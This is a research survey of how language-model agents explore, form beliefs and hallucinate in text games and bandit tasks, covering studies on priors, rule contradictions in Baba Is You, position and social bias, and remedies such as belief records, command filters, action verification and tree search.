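The search programs are only a few lines long. The one for the tree picks the next point at random, favoring branches that have scored well, and it beat every model. GPT-5 mini scored lower with more reasoning on all three tasks, although the difference on the hidden conditions was only 0.01. These results come from one instance of each task, but JafariRaviz and colleagues found the same overall pattern across 50. They didn't test the full GPT-5 above minimal reasoning effort, so the table gives little evidence of how the strongest models perform when they can think at length.

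Published bandit tests of the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The closest is *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), in which an agent repeatedly chose one of two other agents to answer arithmetic questions. It reports that agents explored little compared with the UCB algorithm.

More recent papers have tested for mismatches between knowledge and action outside bandit tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) used tasks that all required an external tool. It measured the share of cases in which a model judged the need for a tool correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. This difference was 42.6 percentage points for a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the reasoning version. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models earned less in strategic games than they would have by choosing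 the best response to their own stated beliefs.

In a test of cancer-treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that frontier models mentioned the correct next step but failed to choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Typically, the model listed several treatments, including the right one, and didn't commit to any. A model can mention an option without identifying it as the best, so these rates may overstate the gap between knowing the right step and choosing it, much as in the Gemma test.

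In reasoning models, the error may occur in the reasoning itself rather than between the reasoning and the action. Okcu and colleagues took the beginning of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning from one gridworld decision, inserted it into another, and made the model act immediately. The model acted according to the inserted text. If that holds more generally, an agent that reasons well about its options and then acts badly has probably gone wrong in the last few sentences of its reasoning.

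### From fifty presses to a text game

*DORA Explorer* (2026) describes the bandit as a minimal "unit test" for exploration, because it has only one state. Unlike a button press in the bandit, a command in a text game can lock a door or use up a lamp, and this changes when it makes sense to try something new.

Suppose a player knows that its best button gives an average reward of 0.8, and that an untried button's average is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For simplicity, assume that one press reveals the average. The untried button's expected reward is 0.5, so trying it loses 0.3 on average. But the player will keep the new button only if it is better, which raises the expected reward of every later press from 0.8 to 0.82. Trying it therefore raises the expected total reward if more than 15 presses remain afterward. In a run of 50, this is true for about the first two-thirds of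 the presses, so an agent that stops exploring after ten gives up expected reward.

Now suppose that the untried option has a probability d of ending the game. Even if the game could go on forever, trying the option is worthwhile only if (1 − d) × 0.82 is more than 0.8, so d must be below about 2.4%. If more than one new command in 41 is fatal, the player should stick with what it has. In such a game, leaving commands untried can be prudent, and an experimenter who measured only action coverage would mistake this for greediness. The risk of ending the game is a weaker reason to avoid new commands when the agent can restore an earlier position, as it could in the Infocom games that Phan and colleagues used.

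UCB can't serve as the standard in a text game either, because it would give infinite value to every command the player hasn't typed, including thousands of pointless ones. The prompt that worked for GPT-4 included the average reward for each button, which nobody could calculate for a game in which most commands occur once and earn no points. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make a similar point about complex environments in general.

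Repeating an action is more reasonable in a bandit task than in a text game. A button's reward varies, so pressing it again provides new information, whereas looking again in an empty drawer in TextWorld does not.

The bandit experiments therefore show that a model can choose badly even with accurate information, but not how often this happens in games. The share of choices that repeated the most frequent action fell from 96% for the 2B model to 14% for the 27B model, which suggests that frequency bias isn't the most likely reason much larger models walk in circles in *Zork I*. However, the planted histories had at most 110 presses, while a long game can fill more than 100,000 tokens. Researchers could test for frequency bias by editing a game's transcript so that a useless command appears more often, without changing the facts, and checking whether the agent types it more.

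The colors of the buttons also give no information about their rewards. Text games contain drawers, keys and locked doors, which appear often in a model's training data, so the model starts a game with priors about where things are and what they do. A bandit with arbitrary labels excludes these priors by design.

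## Experiments on assumptions carried over from training data

The names of things in most text games are informative, unlike the colors of the buttons in a bandit task. A player who reads "bathroom" can expect a shower before one appears in the text. This expectation is a prior, the probability a player assigns to something before seeing any evidence from the game. Priors can fill gaps in a game's description, but they can also lead an agent to act contrary to information the game has already provided.

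### Filling gaps in a description

*9:05* is a short game about a person who has to wash, dress and drive to work. Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues (2020) used it in *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense* to test an earlier kind of agent, which learned by trial and error and stored what it read as a graph of facts. The agent could issue a command about an object only if the object was in its graph.

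In one experiment, the researchers deleted every mention of the sink, toilet and shower from the bathroom's description but left the objects working. The basic agent entered the bathroom and got no further. Two other agents used a language model to add likely facts to the graph, such as that a bathroom has a shower, and both completed the tasks there. A fourth agent used a language model only to favor familiar sequences of commands. It did no better than the basic agent because it still couldn't refer to the unmentioned objects.

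The successful agents correctly believed that the shower existed, but nothing in the text supported this belief, as with the lamp in the closed chest. A strict test of faithfulness would count the belief as a hallucination, even though the agents needed it to make progress.

In TextWorld Commonsense, the player tidies a house by putting each object where it belongs, such as dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, wrote a simple agent that picked up a random misplaced object o and put it in location l with a probability p(l | o) taken from a language model. The agent's scores rose when the researchers gave the language model examples of objects and their usual places, but levelled off after 10 to 15. A good prior was bound to help in this game because common sense defines the right place for each object.

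ALFWorld also contains household objects, but its engine places them at random. The agent in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore starts by giving equal probability to every place where the game could have put an object. If a mug could be in a cupboard or a drawer, a model that strongly expects the cupboard may be right about real kitchens, but it has no reason to expect that in ALFWorld.

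### Changing the names

Researchers can test how much agents rely on meaningful names by replacing them with abstract labels. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) did this with language models that helped build models of small game worlds from records of play. The main method earned less reward with abstract labels, while a second method sometimes did better. This could be because suggestive names can mislead, but the experiment had only ten runs per condition, so the difference may be noise.

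Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, wanted labels with no associations for a game in which the player must open a set of locked doors with a limited number of actions. They tested three kinds with Claude Opus, each in 40 episodes: made-up words such as "mifkand", random strings of letters and digits, and single letters. Single letters worked best; with them, the model solved 26 episodes and never hallucinated.

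Disguising a familiar game can also make little difference to how well models play it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gave models tic-tac-toe and other simple games under new descriptions that kept the same structure. The models often named the original game in their reasoning when the disguise was light and did so much less often when it was heavier, but they played about equally well in both cases. Faulty memories of the original games therefore probably don't explain the models' mistakes.

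### Baba Is You

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the player can change the rules. The map contains word blocks, and three in a line form a rule, such as `WALL IS STOP`. If the player pushes one of these blocks out of line, the rule no longer applies and walls stop being obstacles. If the blocks read `WALL IS YOU`, the player controls the walls.

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated three kinds of level. In the first, the rules match the words' ordinary meanings. In the second, the rules contradict those meanings, as in `LAVA IS SAFE`. In the third, the player has to change the rules partway through. The prompt lists the current rules beside a map drawn in text characters, so a model that treats safe lava as deadly is contradicting its prompt.

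Each model either listed its moves or wrote a Python program to solve the level. The Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before listing their moves. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| | Ordinary rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, program | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
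| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, moves | 28.9 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, program | 62.2 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moves | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, program | 13.3 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| People | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

When it wrote out its moves, Gemini 3 Pro solved 28 of the 45 levels with ordinary rules and six of the 45 with contradictory ones. People's success rate also fell with contradictory rules, but by only 13 percentage points, compared with 49 for Gemini.

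An unsolved level doesn't show that the model made a false assumption about walls or lava, because it may have interpreted the rules correctly but planned badly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved only 8.9% of the levels even with ordinary rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 typically used up its 16,000-token limit on the contradictory levels, so it may often have been cut off before finding an answer.

### Do larger models do worse?

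Xu and colleagues report that larger models can be worse at setting aside ordinary meanings. Their evidence comes from a separate test with 45 situations in which a rule contradicts expectations. The models had to name the next move without reasoning first, and the researchers calculated

ΔP = P(move that follows the rule) − P(move that follows the ordinary meaning)

A negative value means that the model favors the ordinary meaning. The researchers stated the rules either in words or as code, for example as an entry that assigns the value "You" to "Wall". These are the results for the smallest and largest model in each family:

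| Model | Rules in words | Rules as code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 160M | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia, 12B | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen, 0.6B | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen, 32B | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3, 1B | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3, 70B | −0.183 | 0.290 |

The larger models did worse in all three families with the rules in words, but better with code. Xu and colleagues attribute this to larger models' stronger associations with words such as "wall", and say that code keeps these associations from interfering.

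The smallest Qwen model does not fit this account. It had the highest score of all when the rules were written in words, but did much worse when they were written in code. A model of that size is unlikely to understand the altered rules better than one with 50 times as many parameters, so its score may reflect something superficial about the prompt.

Larger models also didn't do worse in actual play. Qwen2.5-72B solved 20.0% of the contradictory levels by writing out moves, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 6.7%. Xu and colleagues write that Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B barely improved on their smaller counterparts at these levels, but their results table includes no smaller Llama or GPT-OSS model for comparison. The evidence suggests that larger models may rely more on ordinary meanings in their immediate guesses, but it doesn't show that they play worse when the rules are strange.

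Writing code also helped the models play, though not always for the reason Xu and colleagues give. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's success by 33 points on both ordinary and contradictory levels, so it seems to have helped the model plan in general. Gemini's gains fit their explanation better, at 9 points on ordinary levels and 18 on contradictory ones. But even when they wrote programs, Gemini and Claude solved fewer than half as many contradictory levels as ordinary ones.

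The best evidence that word meanings interfere comes from a training experiment. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write a program that predicts the result of each move under the current rules, which a conventional search program then used to find a solution. One training version used pairs of examples with the same map and opposite rules, such as `WALL IS STOP` and `WALL IS PASS`, so the model could get both right only by reading the rules. Compared with standard training, the pairs raised success from 88.9% to 93.3% on ordinary levels and from 60.0% to 75.6% on contradictory ones. The search program was the same, so the larger gain on contradictory levels probably means that the model relied less on what walls usually do.

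Repeating this experiment in games that describe their rooms in sentences would be useful, because the agent wouldn't also have to read a map. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) provides versions of ALFWorld with moved objects and altered conditions for using them. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real physical laws with altered ones behind the same interface.

### The order of the options

When agents choose from a list of commands, the order of the list can affect their choice. In a strategy game used for *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a small Llama model took the first option in 72.5% of decisions of one type, compared with 29.5% for random choice. After the researchers shuffled the list, so that good moves were no more likely to come first, the model still took the first option 62.4% of the time, compared with 22.1% for random choice. Most of the preference was therefore for the position itself.

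Other models depend less on an option's position. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reversed the list of options in games with hidden information and measured how much each model's choices changed. On a scale from 0 (ignores the order) to 1 (always takes the first option), the three models tested scored between 0.19 and 0.27.

Models that appear to prefer the first option may instead prefer its label. When *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* listed option B before option A, the models still favored A. The bias was much weaker when the prompt included the model's stated beliefs about its opponent's strategy.

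Order may matter more when an agent has to gather its own information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on web searches rather than games. The researchers swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The swap had a detectable effect on nine models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received all the documents in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one. An agent that is satisfied with the first result it opens may never read the second. However, the models also had more evidence when they received all the documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

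People also have position biases. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that position bias was low in most of its language-model agents and higher in its human participants.

### Treating characters differently

Nobody seems to have measured social bias in exploration games such as *Zork*. The closest study of whole games uses Werewolf, a game played through conversation. Each night, two werewolves secretly kill a player, a Seer learns one player's role, and a Guard protects one player. During the day, everyone discusses the deaths and votes on whom to eliminate.

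In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing*, Qingquan Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 96 games in which GLM-3, an older relative of GLM-4.6, played all seven characters. They then swapped the genders of the other players and checked whether each agent made the same choice at night. The Seer did so 63.5% of the time and the Guard 35.3%. The researchers treat 100% as perfectly fair.

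That standard assumes the model would repeat its choice if nothing had changed. On the first night nobody has spoken, so a Guard has almost no basis for choosing, and two runs of the same prompt could easily produce different answers. Changes after a gender swap would be evidence of social bias only to the extent that they were more frequent than changes between identical prompts.

The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence. One Guard chose to protect a player "who is the only male player other than me". The agents didn't consistently favor one gender, though. They generally trusted a woman more when she led the discussion, but found male Seers more persuasive than female Seers in that position.

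A second study covers more kinds of group but only single decisions. Bingkang Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAMER*, had seven models play video-game characters who set discounts for customers, shared resources among teammates, or decided whether to raid a rival. The prompts varied the characters' class (their occupation in the game), race, age or nationality. For a decision that consists of one number, the fairness score is

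score = 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + standard deviation ÷ average))

where the standard deviation measures how much the decisions vary between groups. Shi and colleagues count a model as fair if it scores above 95%. When race varied and the decision was a discount, GPT-4.1 scored 78.2% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 97.7%. Assuming a natural logarithm and an average discount of 30%, the standard deviation would be about 10 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and less than one point for Qwen.

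The score doesn't show which groups got the better deal. The benchmark also includes invented races and occupations such as wizard, so some differences in treatment, such as charging wizards more than barbarians, aren't prejudice about people. According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more biased, but the average scores of the 8B and 70B Llama models differ by only one point (85.9% and 84.9%).

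### When a prior becomes a bias

The belief update shows when an expectation from training helps. Suppose a player believes that a bathroom has a shower with probability 0.95, and that a game would leave an existing shower out of its description one time in five. If the description mentions no shower, the probability becomes

(0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.79

Trying to use the shower is therefore well worth a turn. If the game replies that the room has no shower, and such replies are reliable, the probability of finding one falls to zero. An agent that still keeps trying is biased, even though its original expectation was reasonable.

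A rule in *Baba Is You* is just as decisive. While `LAVA IS SAFE` is in force, lava is not deadly, however strongly a player expects it to be. But the notice boards in HalluWorld can be wrong, so an agent is right to give some weight to its prior expectations when it reads one.

A mistaken prior may do no harm if the agent updates it correctly. Suppose ALFWorld has put a mug in one of four places with equal probability, and the agent gives the cupboard a probability of 0.7 and the other places 0.1 each. It will look in the cupboard first, which is as good a choice as any if all four places are equally easy to reach. If the cupboard is empty, the agent's probability for each of the other places rises to one third, which is correct. A prior of zero is more dangerous because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of each observation. If the agent gives the drawer a probability of zero,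 it will never come to expect the mug there.

A command's position in a shuffled list carries no information, and neither does gender in the Werewolf games, because Qingquan Zhang and colleagues gave each role every combination of genders equally often. If a Guard has no other basis for choosing whom to protect, protecting the only other man doesn't reduce its team's chance of winning. But if Guards do this consistently, female players get less protection, so an agent can have a social bias that can't be detected from its score.

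## Trials of belief records, valid-command lists and checks before acting

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the program that runs it. The program can have the model record its beliefs, hold back commands that can't work, or have the model check for mistakes before a command reaches the game. Researchers have tried each of these in text games, but they mostly measured task success rather than false beliefs, so a remedy can look good in these trials without making an agent hallucinate less.

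### A belief state written by the model

Huao Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial, described in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*. Three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb needed one to three wire cuts in a particular color order, and each agent had cutters for only two of the three colors. In every round, an agent could move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and could also message the others.

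The agents could read the rules but only the last two rounds of play. In one version of the experiment, the model also kept a belief state, a short text about the rooms and bombs. It updated this text after each observation, for example by changing a bomb's color sequence from unknown to red, and read it when choosing its next action.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds to defuse all bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
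| Valid actions (%) | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Correct answers about its own knowledge (%) | 80.0 | 97.2 |

The share of invalid actions fell by about half, from 28.2% to 13.9%. The model wrote more in each round, but the team needed fewer than half as many rounds. A planning program that controlled all three agents and shared everything they saw needed six rounds. Each condition had only three trials.

The 50.7% figure measures invalid actions rather than hallucination. Huao Li and colleagues counted an action as valid if the rules allowed it. Their examples of invalid actions are moving to a room that isn't adjacent and using a cutter the agent doesn't have, which they attribute to the model overlooking details in a long prompt. Their examples of hallucination are searching for a bomb that the team has already defused and stating a bomb's color sequence without inspecting it. They describe such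 actions as valid but infeasible, so the count of invalid actions may have missed some of them. The last row of the table is closer to a test of belief, because human annotators compared the agents' answers with the full history of the game.

The short context also limits what the trial shows. An agent that inspected a bomb in round 3 couldn't read the result in round 10 unless it had written the result down, so the belief state restored information that the program had removed. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, actions based on lost history aren't hallucinations. The agents in the Infocom games had their whole history in context and still misremembered it, so a summary might help them less. Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM, which also condense an agent's history, lowered task success in every pairing that Siyuan Liu and colleagues tested.

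### Beliefs kept by a program

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* uses a program written for ALFWorld, rather than the model, to track where the agent is, what it holds and where the object it needs might be. When the agent searches a place without finding the object, the program revises the probability of each possible location, as in the drawer example. The agent can ask the program where an object is and receive the possible locations in order of probability. Each query requires another call to the model but doesn't use any of the agent's 30 moves per task.

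The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two styles of agent, and measured how much reward each agent had earned at every point in its move budget. Every agent did better in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI when the queries were combined with a filter that blocked invalid commands. Sonnet 4.6 already solved most tasks in the first two, so it became only slightly faster there. It improved much more in BabyAI, where it sees only part of a grid at a time.

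A list of the places already searched would be useful even without probabilities, so the researchers gave the Llama and Qwen agents a version that reported only what they had seen. When asked about an object the agent hadn't found yet, this version returned the answer that nobody had observed it. It helped in some cases, but the full version was consistently better. The researchers conclude that agents benefit from information about uncertainty as well as from memory.

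However, the full version also uses information about where ALFWorld can put each kind of object, which the memory version leaves out. Suppose a kitchen has 20 places and the game puts eggs in only seven of them. An agent that searches all 20 in random order needs 10.5 looks on average, and one that knows the seven needs four. Naming the seven places in the prompt might have worked just as well.

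One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the game had already placed it. With only the filter, the agent spent all its moves searching the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners, including places where the game never puts eggs. With the queries, it tried the fridge, a countertop and the microwave, asked again, and then looked in the garbage can.

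A further experiment isolated the effect of the probabilities. The researchers changed ALFWorld so that an object was much more likely to be in some of its possible places than in others. Some agents received probabilities calculated by a program, while others received the same places in random order. Both groups had similar success by the end of the budget, but the agents with the probabilities earned much of their reward sooner, so the probabilities did affect their choices.

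### Mistakes in the record

A written record can preserve a mistake. Suppose the agent in the study has found the top drawer empty, so its probabilities for the three drawers are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. It then wrongly writes that the bottom drawer is empty too, which changes the probabilities to 0, 1 and 0. When it opens the middle drawer and finds nothing, no possible location remains. The agent can tell that one of its entries is wrong, but not which one. If the transcript is still in its context, it can look for the reply about the bottom drawer and find none. If the record has replaced the transcript, the agent has to search all the drawers again.

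The bomb-defusal agents also passed errors to one another. In one case, Alpha told its team that it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie knew that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8. Although Alpha kept a belief state, it missed that it had never arrived and answered that Charlie might assume Alpha would eventually learn the contents.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, studied replacing the transcript entirely with the record. The model writes a list of facts about the game, then must predict the game's next reply from that list and the next command. They point out that the model can't recover any information it leaves out of the list. They trained their model for this task, so their method changes the model's weights.

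They compared this model with one that could still read the history when it made its prediction. In the hardest TextWorld cases, Qwen3-32B predicted the next reply about equally well without the history (0.71) and with it (0.69), but its written record scored 0.53 without the history and only 0.43 with it. A model that has both a record and the history can neglect the record and still predict well, so an agent's good play is weak evidence that its written beliefs are accurate.

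These scores don't measure hallucination directly. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the listed facts that are correct) and recall (the share of the required facts that are on the list):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A record that contains a third of the required facts and nothing else scores 0.5, and so does one that contains all of them plus twice as many others. The extra facts in the second record might be false, whereas the first has no false claims. But the extra facts could also be true, because Gao and colleagues count only the facts needed for the game's next reply as correct.

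Checking each entry before adding it can help keep errors out of a record. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Manuals and Tasks*, used this method to prepare a document about a house before the agent received any task there. Their program explores the house, marks missing facts as "Unknown", and chooses further actions that might reveal them. A model proposes changes to the document, then compares each one with the transcript and accepts, revises or rejects it.

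On 25 TextWorld cooking games, the document raised the success rate of a ReAct agent with DeepSeek-V3 from 37% to 95%. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 93% to 100% with no step limit, and from 33% to 83% with a limit of 50 steps.

These results mostly show the value of knowing the house in advance. The program had explored the same house and could return to an earlier point by replaying its moves, while the agent without the document started with no knowledge of the house. The comparison doesn't show how much checking each entry contributed. Checked entries can also go out of date. If the document lists the knife as being in a drawer and the agent takes the knife, the entry becomes false, and the agent has to notice this itself.

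### Lists of valid commands

A program with access to the game engine can give the agent a list of every valid command. After the agent has found the top drawer empty, the list might include `examine top drawer`, `open middle drawer`, `open bottom drawer` and `open chest`. An agent that falsely believes it has the key can't choose `unlock door`, because the list doesn't contain it. The agent might work out that it has no key, or it might keep its belief and choose another command. An agent that still believes the key is in the top drawer can keep choosing `examine top drawer`, because that command remains valid.

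Giving an agent a list of valid commands also prevents researchers from detecting false beliefs by counting impossible commands, because the count falls to zero whatever the agent believes. Yubo Li and colleagues offered their models only valid actions, and the models still got some facts about the game wrong. A list can introduce a bias too, as with the small Llama model that favored whichever option came first.

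A filter is a similar remedy that lets the agent write its own commands. The one in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* predicts whether a command is valid. If it predicts that a command is invalid, it blocks the command and explains why, for example that the agent must free its hand before picking something up. This requires another call to the model but doesn't use a game move. In ALFWorld, the same mistake uses up a move and the game gives no reason.

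In ALFWorld, the filter alone improved the results of the Llama agent with ReAct prompting, and the belief queries improved them further. In ScienceWorld, the researchers used the game to determine which commands were valid, so the filter made no mistakes, but its feedback was generic. One of the Qwen agents gained nothing from the filter in that game. In BabyAI, the filter made little difference to Sonnet 4.6, probably because that model rarely proposed invalid commands.

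A filter that catches invalid commands can help an agent even if its beliefs about the game stay the same. If a fifth of the agent's commands are invalid, only 24 of its 30 moves do anything. With the filter, it can use all 30, which would probably raise its success.

### Looking for evidence against a command

Many mistaken commands are valid, so no list or filter will stop them. BLACKSWAN, a method from Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, is meant to catch these. Whenever the agent proposes a command that would change the environment, the program delays it and takes the model through three steps:

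1. Expect: the model states what the command should achieve.
2. Suspect: the model lists up to five specific ways in which this could turn out to be wrong.
3. Test: the model looks for evidence about each suspicion, either in the transcript or by using commands that change nothing. It then confirms the suspicion, dismisses it, or defers it if no evidence can settle the matter.

If the model confirms a suspected problem, it drafts a replacement command; otherwise, the program runs the original. The model can redraft up to three times, after which the program runs the last draft even if the model has found a problem with it.

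Suppose the agent in the study proposes `unlock door`. It suspects that it doesn't have the key, types `inventory`, and learns that it is carrying nothing. It then proposes `open middle drawer`, which goes through the same check. This takes at least eight calls to the model and two game moves. Without the check, the agent would have tried the door, learned from the game that it had no key, and opened the middle drawer, using two calls and two moves. The check doesn't help here because the failed command does no harm and the game's response corrects the belief anyway. It would be much more useful before an action that succeeds and can't be undone, such as sending a password to the wrong colleague.

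Oh and colleagues tried the method in ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-27B. The agent had 50 commands for each task, and every test counted against this limit. It succeeded on 98.8% of tasks without the check and 99.5% with it. The difference is about one of the 134 tasks in ALFWorld's test set of unseen homes, which is within the variation between runs. Because the agent already succeeded almost every time without the check, this trial can't show whether the check works.

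The baseline is surprisingly high, given that the best model in the TALES collection averaged 83.3 in ALFWorld. This may be partly because Oh and colleagues gave the agent two worked examples and a description of each command, including the rule that it can carry only one object at a time. The most common problem Cui and colleagues saw was that agents failed to work out this rule. The models and prompts also differed in other ways, but telling an agent the rules may sometimes help more than checking its commands.

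In ALFWorld, the agent could test its suspicions only with `look`, `inventory` and `examine`, none of which opens a container or moves the agent. These commands can expose a false belief about what the agent is holding. But if the agent suspects that the key isn't in the middle drawer, it can find out only by opening the drawer, which is the command it is supposed to be checking. It has to defer the suspicion and run the command.

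The method did much better in AppWorld, where an agent carries out a user's requests in simulated phone apps. On the harder of its two test sets, BLACKSWAN raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 58.4% to 84.7%. ACCORD, which checks whether an action's conditions hold, reached 63.5% when Oh and colleagues rebuilt it and 69.8% in its original report. To find out what caused the improvement, Oh and colleagues varied two features separately, with the model's extended thinking turned off. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

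| | Model writes its list before testing | Model writes no list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks how the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Asks what the action requires | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for reasons against an action helped only when the model had to commit to those reasons before testing them. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because a model that raises and tests its doubts at the same time tends to raise ones it expects to resolve easily.

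On three of the four models tested, the BLACKSWAN check cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running the agent without it. It also missed many failures, rejecting the agent's final action in only 20.7% of failed tasks, compared with 2.9% of successful ones. The most common error was leaving out a required change, which a check on proposed actions is poorly suited to catch because the agent never proposes the missing action.

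### Warnings learned from earlier runs

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, leave the language model unchanged but train a separate detector to warn it. They start with past runs in which every action has a label, such as illegal, repeated, or taken before its preconditions were met. A language model suggests the labels, and a script selects and filters them.

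The program turns these runs into a graph. Each node is an action, and each link holds the observations that appeared between two actions. A neural network learns from the graph which sequences lead to which errors. During play, the network labels the agent's proposed command before the game receives it. If the network labels the command as an error, the agent reads the warning and tries again.

The detector chose the right label for 64% to 70% of actions in ALFWorld and 62% to 67% in TextWorld, depending on the agent's model. With its warnings, the agents' pass rate rose by an average of 14.69% across four environments and three models. On TextWorld, the pass rate rose from 62.5% to 65.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 70.0% to 75.0% for Gemma 3 27B. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test set of 40 games and gains of one game and two games.

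At this level of accuracy, many warnings could be false. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed commands are errors, and the detector flags two thirds of those and one third of the good commands. It would give about 13 correct warnings and 27 false ones. The real balance may be better, since the published accuracy also counts identifying the wrong type of error as a mistake. Each false warning requires another call and might lead the agent to drop a good command.

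The position of the warning also seems to matter. Qwen2.5 passed 65.0% of the TextWorld tasks when the warning was in the user's message, but 57.5% when it was in the game history. The second score is worse than with no warning, though again by only about two games.

Even poor detectors helped agents. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o labeled only about a third of ScienceWorld actions correctly, but agents still did better with its warnings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its analysis was useful even when the label was wrong. Agents may instead benefit from a second attempt, regardless of the warning's content. Giving warnings at random would distinguish between these explanations.

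Zheng and colleagues also varied how many attempts an agent could make at each command. More attempts improved success at first, while the share of valid commands declined. Agents can therefore do better at a task while issuing a larger share of invalid commands, which is another reason to be careful with the bomb-defusal result.

### Which remedy suits which failure

The remedies address different failures, and their costs fall in different places.

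| Remedy | Failure it can address | What the trials measured | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief state written by the model | Loss of earlier information | Speed, valid actions, answers about own knowledge | Extra text every round |
| Belief kept by a program | Losing track of possible locations | Reward per move | Calls for queries, and a program for each game |
| Document prepared in advance | Not knowing the house | Task success | Exploration before the task |
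| Valid-command filter | Impossible commands | Reward per move | A call for each rejected command |
| Search for evidence against a command | False assumptions behind a command | Task success | Several calls per command, and moves for tests |
| Detector trained on past runs | Repeated or premature commands | Task success, accuracy of labels | Labeled runs and redrafts |

None of these trials reports a hallucination rate. The questions in the bomb-defusal game come closest, but they covered only three trials of a 2023 model with a very short memory. Researchers could learn more by asking the same agent fixed questions during play, with and without a remedy, and recording its false answers separately from its failed tasks.

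An agent may keep looking in the empty top drawer because of a false belief or a frequency bias. A valid-command list permits the repeated command, and BLACKSWAN doesn't check commands that only read. Zheng and colleagues' detector has a label for repeated actions and might stop the repetition, but the label doesn't distinguish between the two causes. A warning could therefore end the repetition and leave a false belief in place.

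Accurate belief records also can't help much when an agent has the facts but fails to find the next sub-goal, as was often the case for JEV in ALFWorld.

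## Trials of search and further training

An agent that has the facts but can't find the next step may find it by trial. If the program can copy the game, it can try each command in a copy, see what follows, and type only the best one in the real game. A developer who can change the model's weights can also train the model on what happens during play. Both methods have raised scores, but often for reasons other than more accurate beliefs.

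### Searching ahead at a trapdoor

Early in *Zork I*, the player finds a trapdoor, a trophy case, a sword and a lantern. Opening the trapdoor soon earns points, but the way down is dark, and a player without a light dies. Taking the lantern earns nothing at first. Zijing Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, use this position to illustrate their method, MC-DML. It combines GPT-3.5 with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a command by simulating what might follow it many times. Each simulation has four stages:

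1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows commands it has tried before, using the formula below to choose among them.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a command it hasn't tried, it adds the resulting position to its tree.
3. Simulation: it types random valid commands from there and adds up the rewards, giving later ones slightly less weight.
4. Backpropagation: it uses the total to update the average reward of every command on the path.

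During selection, the program chooses the command a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · P(a) · √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average reward that has followed command a in position s. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, and N(s, a) is the number of those that used a there. P(a) is the probability the language model assigns to command a, and C is a constant, set to 50 for *Zork I*.

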